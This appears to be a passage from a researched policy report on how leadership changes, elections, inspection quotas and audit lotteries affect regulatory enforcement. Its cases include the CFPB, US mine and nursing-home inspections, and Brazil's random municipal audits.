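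That exception protects mandated work, so the cut falls on the examinations that the bureau chooses for itself. The memo also gives complaints more weight in that choice, but they are a poor guide. The bureau received about 8.27 million complaints in the year to June 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Trump’s CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*. FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* reports that the CFPB attributes much of the surge to credit-repair firms, social media influencers and AI agents that can submit complaints on their own. The bureau has also stopped publishing complaint narratives, partly because it considers the data often misleading.

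By the end of 2025 the CFPB had closed 66 of its 80 open examinations and told the companies that any earlier communications about possible violations were void. The *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* records that it had also closed 1,477 of 1,946 outstanding instructions to companies to correct violations. Some of the instructions had been open since 2012, and some companies had done what the bureau asked, so not every closure was a concession.

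New examinations resumed only in spring 2026. *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026) reports that the bureau selected roughly 70 companies for the year, about half the usual number. More than half of the spring examinations ended in an "expedited review", a historically rare outcome that means supervisors found at most minor lapses. These figures come from a few anonymous sources. Companies could have behaved better than before, but the bureau is supposed to examine the riskiest ones, and a senior examiner had warned staff of "most unpleasant" consequences if they were too aggressive.

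Staff time has fallen by more than the halved number of examinations suggests. The bureau says it has abandoned its old model of eight examiners spending eight weeks at a company for eight hours a day, or 2,560 staff hours. If a new examination uses half as many people for half as long, it takes 640 hours. Half as many examinations, each taking a quarter of the staff hours, would use one-eighth of the total.

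GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026) reports that the bureau has started one enforcement case since the new priorities took effect, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically. Vought told lawmakers in July that the aim was to do "as little damage as possible", and that this did not mean doing as little as possible.

### Why a pause can outlast the leader who ordered it

Vought's time as acting director was due to end in early August 2026, three weeks after the testimony that Williams (2026) covered in *CFPB's Vought testifies for the first time before leaving*. A successor could withdraw the memo in a day, but restoring the examinations would take longer.

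Dilmé and Garrett (2017) model this kind of delay in *Residual Deterrence*. In each period a regulator decides whether to inspect and a new firm decides whether to break the rules. The regulator gains from each conviction and pays for each inspection, with an added start-up cost if it did not inspect in the previous period. The US Federal Trade Commission faced such a cost when it turned to large companies' privacy offences in the late 2000s and needed a forensics laboratory, new experts and equipment.

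Suppose an inspection costs 2, a conviction is worth 10, and restarting inspections after a pause costs another 3. A regulator that considers only the current period will keep inspecting if the chance of catching an offence is above 20% (2 ÷ 10), but will restart only if the chance is above 50% (5 ÷ 10). If 35% of firms are breaking the rules, an active regulator keeps inspecting and an idle one stays idle, although they face the same firms and want the same thing. A new head who cares about enforcement as much as the head before the pause may therefore leave the pause in place.

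A head who expects to stay can spread the start-up cost over several periods. If interest is ignored and firms don't change their behaviour, the break-even chance over n periods is 20% + 30% ÷ n, which is 50% for one period, 30% for three and 23% for ten. By this logic, acting heads and heads near the end of their terms are the least likely to restart inspections, because the start-up cost falls in their own term and their successors get most of the benefit.

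In the full model, firms offend less after a conviction because they think the regulator is probably watching. If no more convictions follow, this belief fades and offending returns to its usual level, at which the regulator is again willing to pay the start-up cost. The model therefore predicts delays rather than permanent pauses. It also suggests that the first months of a pause may look harmless because firms are still reacting to past convictions.

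A pause in inspections can last indefinitely if the regulator cares only about deterring offences, not about convictions themselves. If firms don't expect inspections to continue, they may ignore convictions. The regulator then has no reason to inspect, and the firms turn out to be right. Dilmé and Garrett show that this is one possible outcome, and that inspections continue in others.

Their start-up cost is the same however long the pause lasts, which is optimistic for real agencies. The CFPB lost 679 employees, almost 40% of its staff, between January 2025 and July 2026, and closed its regional offices. It would need about 100 full-time examiners to add back 70 examinations a year at the old length of 2,560 hours each, and it would have to recruit or retrain many of them before the first extra examination.

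Start-up costs would also help explain why lower enforcement by bank regulators persists under new heads. Brookings' data fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the figures would be the same if new heads agreed with their predecessors' lower level of enforcement.

### Slow starts, vacancies and last-minute rushes

Leaders' behaviour may also follow a pattern within a single term. The best-documented pattern is a rush of cases before a leader leaves. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* cites the SEC's January 2025 announcement of a record number of actions for the first quarter of its fiscal year. The agency's next leaders described the same months as an "unprecedented rush" before the inauguration. Both the leaders who took credit for the rush and those who criticised it reported it, which makes it more credible.

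A rush of lawsuits before a change of leadership may have little lasting effect, because new leaders can easily drop cases that have barely begun. Between 6 December 2024 and 14 January 2025, the CFPB filed six lawsuits that its new leaders dropped by mid-May, including cases against Capital One, Walmart and three large banks that co-own a payments company. In five of the six, the bureau agreed to terms that stop it from filing the same claims again. These six come from a list of abandoned cases, so they don't show whether the bureau was filing more than usual.

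Enforcement figures also fall in the months after a change of leadership, but the rush of cases before the change exaggerates the drop. Federal regulators took 99 enforcement actions against financial firms in the first half of 2025, down from 158 in the previous six months, according to an index covered in National Law Journal's *US financial regulatory enforcement plummets under Trump report finds* (2025). The earlier period includes cases that departing officials hurried to file, so the first half of 2024 would have been a fairer comparison.

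The evidence that enforcement starts slowly under new leaders is mostly anecdotal. SEC leaders say that fraud cases can take two years or more to show results. This is plausible, but it also helps the agency explain its falling numbers. Atkins took over in April 2025, and his first full year produced fewer actions than the year of the handover. If the explanation is right, cases that his staff opened in his first months should begin to appear in the figures for fiscal year 2027.

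Vacancies are even harder to assess. Nobody has separated the effect of the SEC's leadership gap in early 2017 from that of the hiring slowdown. At the CFPB, the planned layoffs and the order for all staff to work from headquarters are on hold until the Senate confirms a director. The lack of a permanent director may delay a return to normal examinations, but it has also delayed further cuts.

### Why studies struggle to isolate tenure

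None of this settles whether enforcement weakens as a leader's years in office add up. The main obstacle is arithmetic:

years served = calendar year − year of appointment

Suppose one head runs an agency from 2013 to 2016, and it carries out 100, 97, 94 and 91 inspections in those years. Under the next head, from 2017 to 2020, it carries out 88, 85, 82 and 79. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly.

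| Explanation | Effect of each year served | Effect of each calendar year | New head's starting point relative to the predecessor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders lose energy | −3 | 0 | −12 |
| Conditions worsen for everyone | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Leaders tire quickly while conditions improve | −5 | +2 | −20 |

In the last row, the new head starts 20 inspections lower but gains 8 from four better years, which gives the observed 88. More generally, a researcher can add any number to the effect of a year served, subtract it from the effect of a calendar year, and add it to the effect of being appointed a year later. The three changes cancel out, so the predictions stay the same, and no amount of data from the agency is enough to tell which set of effects is right.

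If a researcher allows every agency head a separate starting point and every calendar year its own effect, these two adjustments together account for any steady decline over a head's tenure. Adding more agencies does not solve this problem. The adjustments can't account for a bend, such as a regular dip in enforcement in a head's first year followed by a recovery. Researchers can therefore estimate slow starts and final rushes more easily than a gradual decline, provided they know when each head expected to leave.

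To estimate a gradual decline, researchers need an extra assumption. They can compare agencies whose heads took office in different years, assuming that heads appointed earlier don't differ systematically from those appointed later. Suppose one agency kept the same head from 2017 to 2020, whose time in office rose from one year to four. Another agency's head had served three years in 2017 and was replaced by someone who had served one year by 2020. If each year of service reduces inspections by 3, the first agency loses 9 inspections and the second gains 6, apart from any effect of national conditions on both. The difference is 15 inspections over five years of service, or 3 per year. If the second agency's new head was stricter than the old one for reasons other than being new, this estimate would be wrong.

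Leaders who run an agency twice, with a gap in between, help researchers study the effect of tenure without assuming that different people are alike, because their tenure restarts while the person stays the same. But such leaders are rare, and they may know the job better the second time. Departures caused by death or sudden illness are also useful because neither the outgoing head nor the firms could have planned around the date. This removes the rush before a departure, although the vacancy that follows may still slow the agency down.

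Better records would help with any of these designs. Most published figures date a case by when the agency files or closes it, so a new head gets credit or blame for investigations that a predecessor began. If an SEC fraud case takes two years from opening to filing, a chair who serves four years will spend roughly the first two filing cases opened under a predecessor. Agencies could instead publish monthly counts of cases by opening date, and say whether a complaint prompted each case.

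## Elections

Elections are easier to study than a leader's years in office, because the law usually fixes the date long in advance and different places often vote in different years. Researchers can therefore compare regulators in a state that is about to vote with regulators in one that is not. Most such studies have found that enforcement changes near an election, but the direction varies.

### Why planned work should move first

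An official who wants to avoid controversy before an election can most easily do so by postponing planned inspections and other proactive work. Complainants will protest if they are ignored, but nobody outside the agency is waiting for a planned inspection. In *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation*, a study of water pollution, Gulen and Myers (2018) argue that lax enforcement suits politicians because it is "less observable" than a grant or a new law and so loses them less support elsewhere.

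The same secrecy limits what the official gains. A driver who doesn't get a ticket seldom knows he would have got one the year before. Quiet leniency probably helps the official more by preventing anger than by winning gratitude, whereas toughness meant to win votes has to make the news.

The best test of whether discretionary work changes first comes from US insurance regulation. Voters elect the insurance commissioner in some states, and the governor appoints one in others. Leverty and Grace (2018), in *Do elections delay regulatory action?*, followed about 3,200 property and liability insurers from 1989 to 2011, a period that included 300 elections for commissioner or governor. Regulators were 78% less likely to intervene in a failing insurer in the year before an election than in an ordinary year.

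Leverty and Grace checked whether the regulators were simply busier before elections. State departments had as many staff monitoring insurers' finances then as at other times, and those staff carried out as many routine examinations. But the number of examinations that commissioners requested at their own discretion followed a strong electoral cycle, even though the number of insurers that met the conditions for one did not.

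Leverty and Grace found that elected insurance commissioners delayed interventions before every election, while appointed ones did so only when the governor who appointed them faced a close race. The delays shrank after 1994, when a model law requiring regulators to act once an insurer's capital fell below set levels took effect. The law works on the same principle as an inspection floor, and it restrained appointed commissioners more than elected ones. There was also some evidence that waiting made the eventual failures more expensive.

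Elections can also affect work that starts with an outside request. Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2026), in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency*, compared similar freedom-of-information requests that state and city agencies received shortly before an election and at other times. In places with high corruption, agencies rejected and delayed more of the pre-election requests. A delay is harder to notice than a refusal because a wait of a few weeks looks much like an ordinary backlog.

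### Leniency towards voters

Enforcement tends to weaken before an election when the people it penalizes can vote. In California, voters elect the county sheriff, whose deputies write traffic tickets. Su and Buerger (2025), in *Playing politics with traffic fines*, found that traffic fine revenue per resident was 9% lower in sheriffs' election years than in other years. Their data cover 57 counties from 2003 to 2020, according to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center. Su told PsyPost that the drop was about 15% in competitive races, more than twice the drop in less competitive ones, and that revenue recovered immediately afterwards. Court fines, which sheriffs don't control, showed no such cycle.

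Californian counties normally elect their sheriffs in the same year as the governor, so the study cannot compare counties that were electing a sheriff with counties that were not. Something else that happens in those years could contribute to the lower revenue, or people could have driven more carefully.

In Italy, police write fewer traffic tickets in mayoral election years, but probably not because people drive more carefully. Mayors oversee the local police, and towns hold mayoral elections in different years. Bertoli and Grembi (2019), in *The Political Cycle of Road Traffic Accidents*, studied almost 2,000 municipalities in Lombardy and Veneto between 1995 and 2016. In election years, tickets fell, but accidents that injured someone rose by 1.5% and the number of people injured rose by 2%. Deaths did not change. Bertoli and Grembi estimate the cost at about €3 per resident per election.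 They also cite Bracco (2018), who found the same fall in tickets across all Italian municipalities.

In the few towns that reported what each ticket was for, the police issued fewer tickets for parking and other minor offences, but not for speeding or drink-driving. Parking tickets seem unlikely to prevent injuries, so the drop in tickets may not explain all the extra accidents. However, the effect on injuries was smaller in towns near a national police station, and accidents fell in national election years. Both findings suggest that the mayors' police were responsible.

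Regulators can also be more lenient where votes matter most, regardless of when the next election is. US presidential candidates win elections state by state, so campaigns concentrate on the battleground states that either party could carry. Gulen and Myers asked whether regulators treat polluters in those states more gently. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires plants that discharge into rivers and lakes to hold a permit, which usually limits what they may release. Gulen and Myers ranked the states by their Democratic vote after each election and classed those with the middle 150 of the 538 electoral votes as battlegrounds until the next one. They compared plants in the same industry, no more than 25 miles apart, on opposite sides of a border between a battleground state and a non-battleground state. Many of these plants face each other across a river.

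The comparison covers 11,398 plants between 1976 and 2014. In an average year, regulators found violations at 10.9% of the plants in battleground states and 22.8% of the plants across the border in non-battleground states. Some of that gap may come from lasting differences between the states, so what happened when a state's battleground status changed is more convincing evidence.

| Change after a presidential election | Gap in violation rates in the four years before | Gap in the four years after |
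|---|---|---|
| State becomes a battleground, compared with neighbouring battlegrounds | 8.48 points higher | 3.16 points higher |
| State stops being a battleground, compared with neighbours that were not battlegrounds | 7.27 points lower | 1.71 points lower |

Violation rates moved by about 5.5 percentage points in each case. A model that compares each plant with itself over time, and accounts for industry trends and the state's economy, gives an effect of 5.9 points. Battleground status therefore seems to explain about half of the raw gap. Gulen and Myers also assigned battleground status using 10,000 simulations of realistic election results, and only 2.6% of them produced a larger effect.

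The effect was about the same in all four years of a presidential term, so it is not an electoral cycle, and a study comparing election years with other years would have missed it. It was also about the same under presidents of both parties. It appeared only where a state agency ran the permit programme under the EPA's supervision. The EPA ran the programme itself in so few battleground states, sometimes one or two, that its own record is weak evidence either way.

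Lax inspectors are only part of the explanation. The published version, Gulen and Myers (2024), *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations*, adds that battleground states issued looser permits. A plant in a battleground state can therefore stay within its limit while releasing the same water that puts a plant across the river in violation. It is unclear whether any of this wins elections. In *Do Battleground States Get a Break from Regulators?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Gulen and Myers describe their evidence of extra votes for the president's party as limited.

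### Toughness towards people whose votes don't count

An election can make officials stricter when the cost of enforcement falls on outsiders. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bans bribes to foreign officials, and the Justice Department and the SEC enforce it against both US firms and foreign firms that operate in the United States. Cohen and Li (2024), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, linked each US firm to the state of its headquarters and each foreign firm to the state where it had the most subsidiaries. They then compared states that were about to elect a senator with states that were not.

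*The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* finds that the chance of a bribery enforcement action against a foreign firm rose by more than 21% before a Senate election, with no comparable rise for US firms. The pre-election cases were weaker. An earlier draft reports that they were less likely to reach court and that penalties were smaller relative to the bribes. The rise was larger where the senator sat on the Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department. Foreign firms with little business in the United States were the most likely targets, and the senators gained votes.

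Officials have plenty of room to choose when to act, because enforcement actions come an average of eight years after the bribery. The study's main example is Total, a French oil company with its US base in Texas. The Justice Department charged it in May 2013 over payments that had ended in 2004, and Total agreed to a fine of $245.2 million. Its rival Exxon Mobil has its headquarters in Texas, and a Texan senator on the Judiciary Committee was up for re-election in November 2014. That election was more than seventeen months after the case, which weakens the example.

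The size of the effect is also uncertain. Cohen and Li estimated it at 23% in their 2021 draft, over 200% in a later draft and 21% in the final version. Their main analysis counts a firm as a target in the year of the action and in every later year. When they count only the year of the action, actions against foreign firms rise before elections by 5 or 6 per 10,000 firms a year, which is only marginally significant, and actions against US firms rise by 3, which is not significant. The two increases are too close to show that officials treat the groups differently.

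Criminal defendants are another group with few votes. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) finds that US district attorneys, whom voters usually elect, send more people to prison in election years, especially when they face an opponent. The increase is about as large as the difference in severity between a state's median district attorney and one at the 80th percentile. Prosecutors mostly handle arrests the police have already made, so elections seem to have changed how severely officials treated cases, not how they found them.

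In Chile, living in the district matters less than whether the government needs a group's votes. About a quarter of Chilean workers have informal jobs, outside the protection of labour law. Gainza, Espejo and Livert (2025), in *The Right and the Politics of Labor Informality Enforcement*, counted planned labour inspections per 1,000 companies in all 345 municipalities from 2005 to 2019. Right-wing governments inspected more in municipalities where the last presidential vote had been close. A margin one percentage point narrower was associated with 0.33 more inspections per 1,000 companies, but the effect disappeared where the margin was above ten points. The owners of firms that hire informally and the shopkeepers who compete with them both live and vote in these municipalities. Gainza and colleagues think the right was seeking the shopkeepers' votes.

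Gainza and colleagues also found that right-wing governments carried out more inspections in presidential election years. That result is weaker because the right was in office for only one of the four presidential elections in the data, in 2013, so something else that happened that year could explain the rise. Left-wing governments showed no significant leniency before elections. The researchers had expected some because, in Brazil, mayors from the left-wing Workers' Party slowed inspections to win over informal workers.

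### Which studies separate proactive work

| Study | Who bears the cost | Change linked to elections | Separates proactive work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverty and Grace | Failing insurers | Fewer interventions | Yes, for examinations |
| Su and Buerger | Local drivers | Less fine revenue | No, but most traffic tickets are proactive |
| Bertoli and Grembi | Local drivers | Fewer tickets | No, but most traffic tickets are proactive |
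| Gulen and Myers | Plants in battleground states | Fewer violations found, in every year | No |
| Cohen and Li | Foreign firms | More actions | No |
| *Prosecutor Politics* | Defendants | More prison admissions | No, and most cases are reactive |
| Gainza and colleagues | Firms with informal workers | More inspections, under the right | Yes, it counts only planned inspections |

None of these studies follows planned inspections and complaint handling at the same agency through an election. The idea that elections affect proactive work more than complaint handling therefore depends on the argument about visibility and on the insurance examinations, where the comparison is with routine work. Chile could provide a direct test, because complaints prompt somewhat less than half of its labour inspections and the rest are planned.

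The pollution data show why the distinction can be hard to draw. Some violations come to light when a computer checks the plants' own monitoring reports, and others when a plant misses a deadline or an inspector visits. A state agency can also decide that a reading above the limit is not a violation. It could therefore treat a plant leniently without cancelling any inspections or changing the agency's proactive share.

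If an agency cuts its proactive work before elections, the dip can look like a long-term decline. Suppose an agency handles 600 reactive cases a year and normally opens 400 of its own, so 40% of its cases are proactive. If it opens 30% fewer of its own in an election year, the proactive share drops to 32%, then returns to 40%. The share averages 38% over the four-year cycle. A researcher who compared only a normal year with the next election year would report a steep fall even though nothing lasting had changed.

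### Democratic control

One objection is that officials should respond to elections. Voters elect sheriffs and governors to influence what they do, and the law gives officials discretion in enforcement partly so that they can listen to voters. If drivers think the police write too many tickets, a sheriff who writes fewer is representing them. Parties also disagree about regulation. *Controlling the Regulators* (Bergquist 2019) finds that the party in control of a state's government shapes its environmental regulation, which is what many of its voters wanted. The evidence on prosecutors also supports this view, since the election-year effect declined between 1986 and 2006 as the American public became less supportive of harsh punishment.

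The timing of election-year changes in enforcement undermines the defence that officials are responding to public opinion. Drivers who want fewer tickets presumably want fewer every year, so a sheriff who returns to the old level right after the election is not responding to a change in what they want. Research on political cycles generally assumes that voters judge officials by their most recent actions, and a sheriff who eases off for one year in four is taking advantage of this. People whom prosecutors sent to prison in an election year, but would not have sent the year before, can also object that this is unfair, whatever the public wants.

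Voters also need to know about a policy before they can approve of it. *Blue states push EPA to resume enforcement* (King 2026) reports that the Democratic attorneys general of 13 states wrote to the EPA in March 2026 to demand that it abandon its new "compliance first" approach, which they could do because they knew about it. Critics could also attack the CFPB's new priorities in 2025 because a memo set them out. Both changes may reduce enforcement far more than an electoral cycle would, and if they last, they are enforcement drift. But they are easier to defend as democratic choices because voters can punish or reward the people responsible.

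Unannounced leniency timed to an election can't be defended as something voters chose. Candidates do not campaign on letting factories in battleground states pollute more than factories in neighbouring states, and people in those neighbouring states cannot vote in the state that issued the permit. *Fiscal Enforcement and Elections in the context of high corruption* describes relaxed enforcement around elections as possible "electoral corruption", a misuse of power. That label fits best when someone ordered the leniency, which most of these studies can't show. Gulen and Myers point out that a cautious regulator may go easy on a politically important state without being asked, to avoid a conflict.

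Voters may endorse only part of a change in enforcement. Sebastián Piñera, the conservative who won Chile's presidency in 2009 and 2017, campaigned both times on better labour inspection, and under his governments the inspectorate's budget grew by 11% and its staff by 3%. Chileans who voted for him could expect more inspections, but they had less reason to expect that inspectors would concentrate on places where the last presidential race had been close.

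An agency cannot announce all its enforcement plans in advance, since a police force that lists the roads it won't patrol encourages speeding on them. But it can publish its inspection counts soon after each month ends, so voters can see any pre-election dip before they vote. Fixed publication dates would matter because Fisman and colleagues found pre-election delays.

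## Inspection quotas and random selection

Officials can cut planned inspections before an election or on a new leader's orders because the law usually lets them decide how many to carry out and where. Legislatures can limit that choice with an inspection floor, which sets a minimum number of visits, or a lottery, which picks sites at random so that nobody can spare a favoured firm. Both send inspectors to some places that an expert would have left alone, so legislatures have to judge whether the protection is worth the lost visits elsewhere.

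### Four visits a year

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 sets a yearly minimum of four complete inspections for an underground mine and two for a surface mine. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, carries out these inspections. During each full inspection of an underground coal mine, an inspector reviews the mine's records and checks its roof, gas, dust, ventilation and electrical equipment in every area that people can reach.

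In fiscal year 2006, MSHA made fewer than the required minimum number of inspections at 107 of the country's 731 underground coal mines, or 15%, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Underground Coal Mine Inspection Mandate Not Fulfilled Due to Resource Limitations* (2007). About 7,500 miners worked at those mines. MSHA skipped 147 inspections in all, 125 of them in southern West Virginia, where it skipped at least one at more than half the mines.

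Money was the main problem. Between 2002 and 2006, mandatory pay rises increased the labour costs of MSHA's coal inspectorate by 7.7%, while Congress increased its budget by less than 1%. MSHA could not replace people who left, and the number of inspectors fell from 605 to 496. Over the same years, the number of large coal-cutting machines in use, which MSHA treats as a measure of mining activity, rose from 811 to 882. In 2006, miners died in accidents at the Sago, Aracoma and Darby mines, and MSHA took inspectors off regular inspections to investigate. That left too little time even for mandated work, which has priority in the capacity model.

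Managers made the shortage worse by distributing inspectors unevenly. Southern West Virginia had 89 inspectors for 203 machines. If MSHA had spread its 496 inspectors evenly across the country's machines, the district would have had about 114. Headquarters received quarterly reports on missed inspections but could not show that it had used them to move staff.

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) still fell short of its legal minimum number of inspections, but the minimum allowed an auditor to count the missed inspections as breaches of the law. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had no such minimum when it cut its proactive inspections in 2011. MSHA responded to its shortfall with a "100 Percent Plan", under which it paid overtime and sent inspectors to understaffed districts for two weeks at a time. It had also hired more than 270 trainees since July 2006.

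Extra inspections seem to have made mines safer. Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation enforcement*, used data from 2004 to 2009 to separate the effect of higher fines from the effect of more inspections. Mines did not improve when fines rose and inspections stayed the same, but they had significantly fewer accidents when inspections increased as well. In theory, higher fines should work as well as more inspections, because a firm should respond to a 10% chance of a $20,000 fine as it would to a 20% chance of a $10,000 fine.

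### What counts as an inspection

A minimum quota counts visits, so an overstretched inspectorate can meet it with superficial ones. In August 2007 miners died at the Crandall Canyon Mine in Utah. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had completed all seven inspections that the law required there over the previous two fiscal years. But the inspector general's auditors found no record of 16% of the most important steps in those inspections. A supervisor had marked one inspection as incomplete and unsatisfactory. In the last inspection before the deaths, some forms were dated about four months before the inspection began, including the form for evaluating the mine's plan to hold up its roof. The inspector could not explain the dates. MSHA objected that inspectors should spend their limited time finding hazards rather than filling in paperwork. A missing record doesn't prove that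 the inspector skipped the check, but it leaves no way to tell whether the check was done.

An agency can also meet a minimum by changing what it counts. MSHA reported that it had completed every mandatory inspection in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 and missed only one in 2021. In *COVID-19* (2023), the inspector general estimated that MSHA had missed 1,589 between fiscal years 2018 and 2021. Those were only about 2% of the mandatory inspections in that period, but MSHA's figures showed almost none of them.

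Most of the gap came from 982 visits to mines that were not operating when the inspector arrived. MSHA is not allowed to warn a mine that an inspector is coming, so inspectors sometimes find nobody at work. MSHA accepted such a visit in place of an inspection because the inspector had attempted one. The inspector general disagreed because nobody had inspected the mine. In another 598 cases, inspectors had probably recorded the visit under the wrong code, and in the remaining nine, no visit took place.

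MSHA also decides which mines must receive the minimum number of inspections. The act does not mention exemptions for closed or idle mines, so the agency created a list of seven statuses, some of which require no inspections. One is "new mine", for sites that have not yet reported any working hours. A mine can keep that status for years if its operator never reports any. Government Executive (2025) describes an investigation, prompted by two whistleblowers, into MSHA's treatment of mines in the US Pacific territories. When one employee refused to change the mines' statuses, another official changed them. The Labor Department's inspector general had warned in November 2024 that MSHA was misclassifying these mines and not inspecting them as the law required.

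The latest completion figures still depend on which inspections are counted. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's (MSHA's) *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that the agency completed 100% of its mandated inspections in fiscal year 2025. According to its footnotes, this excludes visits to idle mines and visits where someone refused the inspector entry. The surface-mine figure also excludes the Pacific territories, where MSHA expects to fully apply the inspection minimum in 2027.

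Even so, the statutory minimum has probably protected many inspections. MSHA's staff fell by 24% between 2017 and 2026, from 2,152 to 1,635, but it still plans about 20,000 mandated inspections a year. Its budget request cites a presidential order to concentrate enforcement on what statutes squarely authorise, and lists the yearly mine inspections among those duties. The same presidential administration ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to halve its supervision, much of which the bureau had chosen for itself. MSHA's work beyond the statutory minimum is also less protected. In 2025 it carried out comprehensive health inspections at 35.1% of metal and non-metal mines, slightly below its target of 37%.

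### Nursing homes and the pull of complaints

US nursing homes that take federal money must undergo a "standard survey", an unannounced inspection of their care and safety, at least every 15 months. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays state agencies to carry out the surveys. The same agencies investigate complaints from residents and their families. If a complaint suggests that a resident is in immediate danger, surveyors generally have to visit within three days.

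Both jobs draw on a budget that Congress has kept at about $397 million a year since fiscal year 2015, apart from top-ups of $10 million in 2024 and $40 million in each of the next two years. CMS acknowledges in its 2027 budget request that it has reduced support for standard surveys to pay for the growing number of complaint surveys. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS budget proposal would shift nursing facility oversight*, CMS also told state agencies to put complaints first. In 2024 the states carried out 63,015 complaint surveys and 10,453 standard surveys at combined skilled nursing and nursing facilities, the most common type of home.

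| Fiscal year | Standard surveys completed or expected at these homes |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 74% |
| 2025 | 69% (estimate) |
| 2026 | 67% (projection) |
| 2027 | 78% (projection, if Congress grants a $50 million increase) |

The later percentages are CMS's estimates of what the money will cover, but the count of actual visits looks better. *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that 87% of homes had received a standard survey in the 15 months to May 2026. The other 13%, roughly 1,900 homes, were overdue, and about 3% had not had a standard survey since before January 2024. The longest delays seem to have become less common. At the end of fiscal year 2023, 11.3% of homes had gone more than two years without a survey, according to an analysis that the trade publication McKnight's reported. Around then, 32 state agencies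 had at least a fifth of their inspector posts vacant.

Standard surveys are required by law but still get displaced, because the law also requires the same staff to investigate complaints, on shorter deadlines. A state agency that misses a standard survey in March can still do it in April, but if a surveyor ignores a report that a resident is in danger, the resident may die within days. A minimum inspection quota protects visits from work that officials can put off, but does little to protect them from more urgent work.

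This is a problem because standard surveys find most deficiencies, or breaches of federal requirements. KFF reports that they accounted for three-quarters of those recorded in the most recent cycle. Complaint surveys outnumbered standard ones by about six to one in 2024. If both ratios held for the same period, a standard survey would find about 18 times as many deficiencies as a complaint survey. The real ratio could be quite different, since the two sources cover different periods and a complaint survey may deal with a single urgent case of neglect. But a surveyor investigating one resident's fall will not usually check the kitchen, the medicine cupboard and the staff rota.

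### Brazil's audit lottery

A lottery can protect inspections from favouritism, which a minimum quota cannot do. Brazil's federal government gives large sums to municipalities, and local officials have stolen some of the money through rigged purchasing, inflated invoices and diversion, as J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* explains. If federal officials chose which mayors to audit, they could spare their allies and pursue their opponents. From 2003 the government made the choice by lottery.

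EGAP's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations* describes Brazil's random audits of local governments. The federal government regularly drew municipalities by lottery. Auditors from the Controladoria-Geral da União, the federal audit office, visited each one, examined its accounts and inspected the public works that federal money was supposed to have paid for. The office published its findings online and sent them to the media.

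The lottery also let researchers measure what the audits achieved. Normally, they cannot compare audited towns with others, because auditors go where they suspect trouble and nobody knows how much corruption there is in a town without an audit. In Brazil, some towns were drawn more than once. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* reports a sample of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so 292 were repeats. Because only chance separated the two groups, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare what auditors found in previously audited towns with what they found in towns facing their first audit.

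Corruption was 8% lower in towns that had been audited before than in similar towns audited for the first time. A past audit also raised the chance of later legal action against a town's officials by 20%. Avis and colleagues conclude that corruption fell mostly because officials feared legal and other non-electoral penalties, and less because they feared losing votes.

The 8% fall is modest, but it measures only the extra effect of having been audited. Every eligible mayor knew their town might be drawn next, and that threat may have restrained even mayors whose towns were never drawn. The comparison cannot capture this effect because both groups faced the threat.

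A town's chance of being audited fell as Brazil's programme aged. In the first 27 months, from May 2003 to July 2005, auditors visited 669 municipalities, or about 300 a year. The other 1,570 or so audits in the sample took place over nearly ten years, until early 2015, at about 165 a year. Brazil has roughly 5,500 municipalities, so a town's yearly chance of an audit fell from about 5% to 3%, and its chance of at least one audit in a mayor's four-year term fell from about 20% to 11%. The government still decided how often to hold the lottery, so it could reduce audits without interfering with the draw.

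### The arithmetic of a lottery

The chance of at least one audit over several years is one minus the chance of escaping every year:

chance of at least one audit in n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is a firm's yearly chance of an audit. If p is 25%, the firm's chance of escaping audit for four years is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so its chance of at least one audit is about 68%. If p is 10%, the chance of escaping is about 66% and the chance of at least one audit is about 34%.

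An annual lottery that selects 25% of firms takes as many visits as inspecting every firm once every four years in a fixed order. But out of 100 firms, the lottery misses about 32 over four years, visits about 42 once, and visits about 26 two or more times.

The repeat visits make the lottery a threat. Under a fixed order, a firm that has just been visited knows it is safe for three years, whereas under the lottery its chance of a visit next year is still 25%. The lower that chance, the larger the penalty must be. A firm that cares only about money and stands to gain $1 million by breaking a rule for a year will be deterred by a fine above $4 million if the yearly chance is 25%, and above $10 million if it is 10%. These figures assume that an audit always finds the offence, but few audits are that reliable.

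A lottery can also protect officials from blame. Regulators who fear blame for a mistaken investigation, as in Leaver's model, may prefer to do nothing. When a lottery picks the firm, the firm can't accuse an official of singling it out, and the official's reputation doesn't suffer if the audit finds nothing.

### When judgement beats chance

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) measured what is lost by assigning inspections at random in Gujarat, an Indian state with heavy industry. They worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more than before.

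The extra visits achieved little because most of them went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Random visits went to clean and dirty plants alike. Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator and the plants behave, and estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

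The regulator in Gujarat was good at finding extreme polluters but had poor information about most plants. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, an arrangement that a separate 2013 experiment changed. Duflo and colleagues estimate that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. Their result supports giving discretion to officials who try to find the worst offenders. It is less informative about officials who have a reason to avoid them, such as the insurance commissioners who requested fewer examinations before elections.

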